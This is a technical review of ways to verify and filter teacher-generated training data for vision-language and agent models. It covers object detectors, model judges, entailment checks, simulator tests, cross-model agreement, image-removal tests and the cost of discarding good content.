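Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Accurate and Detailed Captions for High-Resolution Images*, used three object detectors to correct captions written by vision-language models. GPT-4o lists the objects in a caption and suggests others that often appear with them, such as a lamp near a table and chairs. The detectors search the image for both the listed and the suggested objects. The program drops an object from the caption if no detector finds it, and adds a suggested object if the detectors' combined confidence reaches 0.5.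 A vision-language model describes a close-up of each added object, and GPT-4o then rewrites the caption without receiving the image.

In a test of the result on 266 crowded, high-resolution photographs, GPT-4o answered POPE's questions from the captions alone. With LLaVA-1.5's captions, the share of its yes answers that were right rose from 46% to 56% on the random questions. The other 44% were still wrong, though some of those errors may come from GPT-4o rather than the captions.

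A detector checks whether the object named in a caption is present, and little else. One corrected caption identifies a race car as a Fiat Abarth 1300 GT, but it was a Fiat 124 Coupe. The detectors can confirm that there is a car, but no step in the pipeline checks the car's model, and nothing checks the caption after the final rewrite.

Detectors also fail more often on some objects than on others. *DASH* (2025) reports a hand check of one detector, with ten images for each kind of object. The detector made no errors on most kinds, but it missed clearly visible pots and faucets and didn't count trucks or vans as cars. A filter built on such a detector would repeatedly delete true sentences about faucets from descriptions of kitchens, and the student could learn to leave faucets out.

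The program must also identify which words name objects. In *CLOSE*, Wang and Lai (2026) examined the 440 hallucinations that CHAIR's standard software reported in captions by Qwen3-VL-8B and found that 127 had been counted by mistake. The software mistook the colour orange for the fruit, "seated" for a seat and "tied" for a tie, and it counted the dog in "no dog". A filter that used the same word list would delete those phrases.

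The check misses invented objects that aren't on its list. Wang and Lai's method blocks a doubtful object while the model is still writing the caption, so the model has to continue in other words. When they checked only the listed objects, the number of invented objects outside the list rose from 153 to 210. In one caption, a model that could no longer write "bowl" wrote "bowel". Checking a much larger vocabulary cut the total number of invented objects from 312 to 9, but also removed 24% of the real ones. A dataset filter that deletes a claim doesn't replace it with a new invention, but one that asks a language model to rewrite the sentence may.

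### Asking a model that can see the image

A vision-language model can check actions, colours and positions as well as objects, as the three models in HalluciDoctor's cross-check did. The check that takes the fewest resources is to ask the model that wrote a caption about each object in it. Wang and Lai showed models only the image and asked, for each object, "Is there a *X* in this image?" The models answered no for 44% to 62% of the objects they had invented and yes for the rest, so this self-check is useful but misses about half of the inventions.

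Stronger judges also miss many errors. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) collected 600 questions about images, had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer them, and planted errors in the answers, such as calling a red car blue or describing a statue in a park that has none. Human reviewers separated the real errors from harmless changes such as paraphrases. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B then judged the answers with access to the images.

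| Way of judging | Planted errors that didn't affect the verdict |
|---|---|
| Score one answer, simple instructions | 32–44% |
| Score one answer on several separate qualities | 25–33% |
| Score one answer against a correct reference | 15–22% |
| Choose between the correct and altered answers, simple instructions | 13–23% |
| Choose between them on several separate qualities | 12–16% |

Choosing between two answers worked best, but a dataset filter can rarely use that method because it has only the teacher's version. The first two rows are closer to what a filter does, but they probably overstate how well the judges detect errors, because Khan and colleagues counted any change in the score as a detection. With simple instructions, the judges also changed their scores for 50% to 57% of the harmless edits. For two of the four judges, the rate for real errors was less than four percentage points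 higher than the rate for harmless edits. Some of the harmless edits may have been borderline, since they came from the same attempts to plant errors, but a filter based on such scores would delete many good answers along with the bad ones.

More reasoning improved the scoring of single answers about images but tended to make comparisons worse. The judges sometimes described an error in their explanation without lowering the score, so a developer may catch a few more errors by reading the explanations. All four models are older than those released in autumn 2026, which may do better.

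### Comparing each claim with the document

For text, the usual check tests whether the source document entails a claim, meaning the claim must be true if the document is. A program splits the teacher's answer into single claims, and a language model labels each one as supported, contradicted or neither. Given the lease that allows a cat but bans dogs, the model should label "The tenant can keep a dog if the landlord agrees" as contradicted.

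This works only if the checker receives the clause that bans dogs. To save money on long documents, a developer may give the checker only the passages that best match the claim. The clause about pets and consent would match well, and on its own it appears to support the claim. Checking against the summary, as CLIPPER's filter did with its outlines, would also fail because the checker wouldn't see the ban.

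Entailment checks can also be too strict. Suppose the lease requires two months' notice and the teacher writes that a tenant who gives notice on 1 March can leave on 1 May. No sentence in the lease gives that date, so a checker that mostly matches wording may reject this correct inference. A developer who then keeps only close paraphrases loses the reasoning that justified using a strong teacher.

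### Running the teacher's work

When the teacher writes commands or code, the developer can run them. For an invented episode with an airline's booking system, the developer can replay the agent's commands in a test copy of the real system and compare the results. The comparison should include the database as well as the replies, because models in EnvSimBench often predicted the right reply but the wrong state.

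In *EmbodyAgent*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) used such a check to teach a vision-language model to control a simulated robot arm. At each turn, the teacher wrote a short explanation and then a program that could request camera images and move the arm. The simulator tested whether the task had succeeded, for example whether an object had ended up in the right place, and only episodes that passed entered the dataset. From 1,620 attempts, the researchers collected 100 episodes, ten for each of ten tasks.

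The test guarantees that the programs, run in that order, completed the task in the simulator, but it checks only that the explanations are present. A teacher could explain that it was moving left to avoid a cup when there was no cup, and the episode would still pass. Vision-R1's answer filter has the same gap.

The student, with 9 billion weights, completed none of 100 test tasks before training and 14 after imitating these episodes. Reinforcement learning, with the same success test as the main part of the reward, raised that to 84. The 84 is slightly optimistic because it comes from the training round that did best on those 100 tasks. No student was trained on unfiltered episodes, so it isn't clear how much the filter contributed to the 14 successes after imitation.

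Reinforcement learning then made worse a problem that the success test had missed. Some episodes reached the goal only after repeated program errors, and the reward for success reinforced those errors too. Test episodes that failed with a program error rose from under 5 in 100 to between 63 and 69, and the success rate fell from 40% to 34% before it recovered. Successes were still increasing when the errors began to spread, so the success rate alone gave no early warning. The reward included a small penalty for errors from the start, but the penalty took more than ten rounds to reduce them.

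Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, avoided running tests at all, because many software projects have few or none. Their data come from two attempts by the same teacher:

1. The teacher receives a randomly chosen function from a real project and a vague statement that there is some kind of bug related to it. It explores the project and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code.
2. The teacher describes this patch as a request for a change.
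3. In a fresh attempt, it receives only the project and the description, and writes a second patch.
4. A program measures how much of the first patch P₁ reappears in the second, P₂.

The measure is

r = lines in both P₁ and P₂ / lines in P₁

Shen and colleagues call an episode "soft-verified" if r is between 0 and 1, and "hard-verified" if it is 1. A high r shows that the description was clear enough for the teacher to make the same change again, but neither label means that the code works. If the first patch introduces a mistake and the second repeats it, r is still 1. The second patch can also contain any number of extra lines, because the formula doesn't penalise them.

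Shen and colleagues detected no difference in performance between students trained on strictly verified, partly verified and unverified episodes. They tested the students on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests for the solutions. Their main model, trained on data selected without a verification threshold, solved 49.5% of the problems, compared with 24.4% for the model it started from. They estimate that generating the data and training a student costs about $2,000 to beat earlier models with fully public code and data, and about $9,000 to match Devstral-Small-2, a strong open-weight model that solved 50.0%.

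The comparison between levels of verification covered at most 7,400 episodes, and the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.066). The estimated effect was large, so with so few training runs the test could have missed a real difference. Shen and colleagues also expect that verification may start to matter once a student model has learned what it can from unverified episodes.

They suggest that an incorrect patch still demonstrates useful skills, such as finding the relevant file and turning an instruction into an edit. The teacher was also working in the real project, so its commands returned real output. This result gives little support for leaving image descriptions unchecked, because the claim in a sentence about a helmet is most of what the student has to learn, and the teacher gets no output from a real system while writing it.

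### Agreement between attempts

Asking a text-only teacher the same question several times gives no new information about the photograph. It can expose a random guess, because the teacher may describe the cyclist with a helmet in three answers and without one in the other two. But a teacher that always includes a clock when it describes an old-fashioned kitchen will do so in every answer, whether or not the photograph shows one.

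Agreement is better evidence of a correct answer when each attempt uses the real input. *Ambient @ EgoLongQA 2026* (Umapathi, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about long videos by running a vision-language model three times. All three answers agreed on 60% to 66% of the questions, and those answers were right 91% to 95% of the time. The system sent the remaining questions to a larger model with extra tools and got only 63% to 67% of them right.

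A developer can also poll different models, but they often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a group is worth:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. They had five open models choose the better of two written answers, each with two styles of prompt, which gave ten judges. The correlation was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

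GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three were therefore equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. These tests used text, and the correlation could be different for images.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between judges from one company and judges from several, so judges from three companies may not give three independent opinions. Adding weaker open models to the three strongest models made the group's errors more varied but slightly lowered the accuracy of its majority vote, from 93.3% to 91.5%.

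Another way to find errors without knowing the correct answers is to look for contradictions. A model that accepts both "there is a clock" and "there is no clock" must be wrong about one of them. However, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a mistake that several models share and apply consistently produces no contradiction.

### What a human audit can show

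People who have the real image or recording can check anything from a misread sign to a sarcastic tone. The main limit is sample size. If one kind of error affects one claim in 1,000, a random audit of 500 claims has only a 39% chance of including at least one example. *DASH* takes ten images for each kind of object, which is a better way to find such weaknesses because a detector that fails on faucets will probably fail on several of the ten faucet images.

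An audit can also supply the figures for the filtering formula, but only if it covers the claims that the filter rejected as well as the ones it kept. In the first example above, 7,000 of the 31,000 rejected claims, almost a quarter, are good. Someone who audited only the filtered dataset could estimate how many errors remain, but not how many good claims the check had rejected.

### Removing the image

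Another test, the opposite of a grounding check, withholds the image or video and discards any question that a model can still answer, since a student could learn to answer it without looking. *CaptionQA* (2025) gives a text-only model each multiple-choice question ten times, reordering the options each time, and discards the question if the model does slightly better than chance. *MMGist* (2026) discards yes-or-no questions if the average accuracy of five models is above 80%, and other questions if it is above 50%. This removed 9,465 questions, or 40.7% of a pool from 18 existing tests.

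The cut-off matters here too. Suppose a question has four options and the test discards it if a model answers correctly without the image in more than 30% of ten tries. Random guessing alone would make the test discard about 22% of the questions that do require the image. A cut-off of 50% would discard far fewer of those but keep more questions that can be guessed without the image. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026), which studies traffic videos, also runs vision-language models with the video to compare the results with and without it for each question.

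*See2Think* (2026) uses a stricter version, which gives the model a detailed caption in place of the image and removes any question the model answers correctly in three of five tries. This suits a collection of problems that depend on vision. It would be a poor filter for lessons from a text-only teacher, because the teacher answered all of them from text, and a lesson about a bike can still help a student that has to recognise the bike in a photograph.

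These studies mostly use the method to clean up test questions, but it also works for training data. It fails to remove questions with false premises. If a teacher invents a dog that isn't in the image and asks for the colour of its collar, no model can reliably guess the answer without the image, so the question appears to require the image. The method therefore needs to be combined with a grounding check.

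Umapathi's entry in the 2026 EgoLongQA contest combined two filters. The contest asks four-option questions about first-person videos of around ten minutes, such as those from a camera in a pair of glasses. An AI agent wrote questions about other first-person videos. One filter discarded questions that a model could answer without the video, and the other checked that the evidence for the answer was visible in the frames. Only 26% of the questions passed both filters, leaving 943 questions about 408 videos.

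A student with about 2 billion weights trained on these questions alone, and its accuracy on unseen videos rose from 27.1% to 54.3%. The test had 70 questions, so the student went from 19 correct answers to 38, and its true accuracy after training could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 66%. Some of the gain may have come from learning the required answer format. An untrained model with 27 billion weights scored 14.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that untrained models often failed to give a usable answer.

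The questions helped less when better data was available. A student trained on 2,936 worked answers from larger models scored 81.4%, and adding the 943 questions didn't change that score. On 500 human-written questions from another source, adding them raised the score from 53.8% to 56.6%. Umapathi didn't train a student on the unfiltered candidates, or with only one of the filters applied, so each filter's contribution is unknown.

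Neither filter caught that the correct option was A in 42% of the questions the agent wrote, and a student could have gained accuracy just by choosing A more often. The fault was in the dataset as a whole, so each question could still be well grounded and impossible to answer without the video. Umapathi had to rebalance the options separately.

### What filtering costs

Removing the last errors usually loses more correct content than removing the first ones. On the milder of two settings, Wang and Lai's method removed 79% of the objects Qwen3-VL-8B invented, after correcting for CHAIR's miscounts, and the captions mentioned 3% fewer real objects. The stricter setting removed 96%, but the captions mentioned 15% fewer real objects.

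Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Generate, but Verify*, found a steeper trade-off with a model that flags and rewrites its own doubtful phrases. A stricter threshold reduced the share of captions with a hallucination from 30.4% to 10.2%, but the captions then covered 26.9% of the objects in the images, down from 52.2%. Both methods work while a model is writing, but filtering a finished dataset requires the same choice of threshold.

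A strict filter probably removes a larger share of the true claims about unusual objects and odd angles than about ordinary ones, because a detector or judge will tend to be least certain about them. None of these studies measures that loss. Dai and colleagues' quota of ten episodes for each task is a partial remedy, since the easiest tasks would otherwise have supplied most of the successes. The student still did worst on the task that had taken the teacher longest to collect, completing it in four of ten tests.

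Filtering also favours short and vague text. If a check wrongly rejects 10% of good claims and the developer discards any lesson with a rejected claim, a correct lesson with two claims has an 81% chance of surviving, and one with ten claims has a 35% chance. Deleting only the rejected claims saves the lesson but leaves it with less detail. A vague claim such as "A woman is in a vehicle" will also pass when "A woman is in a Tesla" might not, so the student sees fewer specific descriptions.

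Deleting errors from a caption doesn't add the objects it left out. Lee and colleagues' pipeline can add missing objects because its detectors also search for things the caption didn't mention. But they search only for what the language model suggests, so the pipeline is more likely to find a lamp beside a table than a dog beside a bike.
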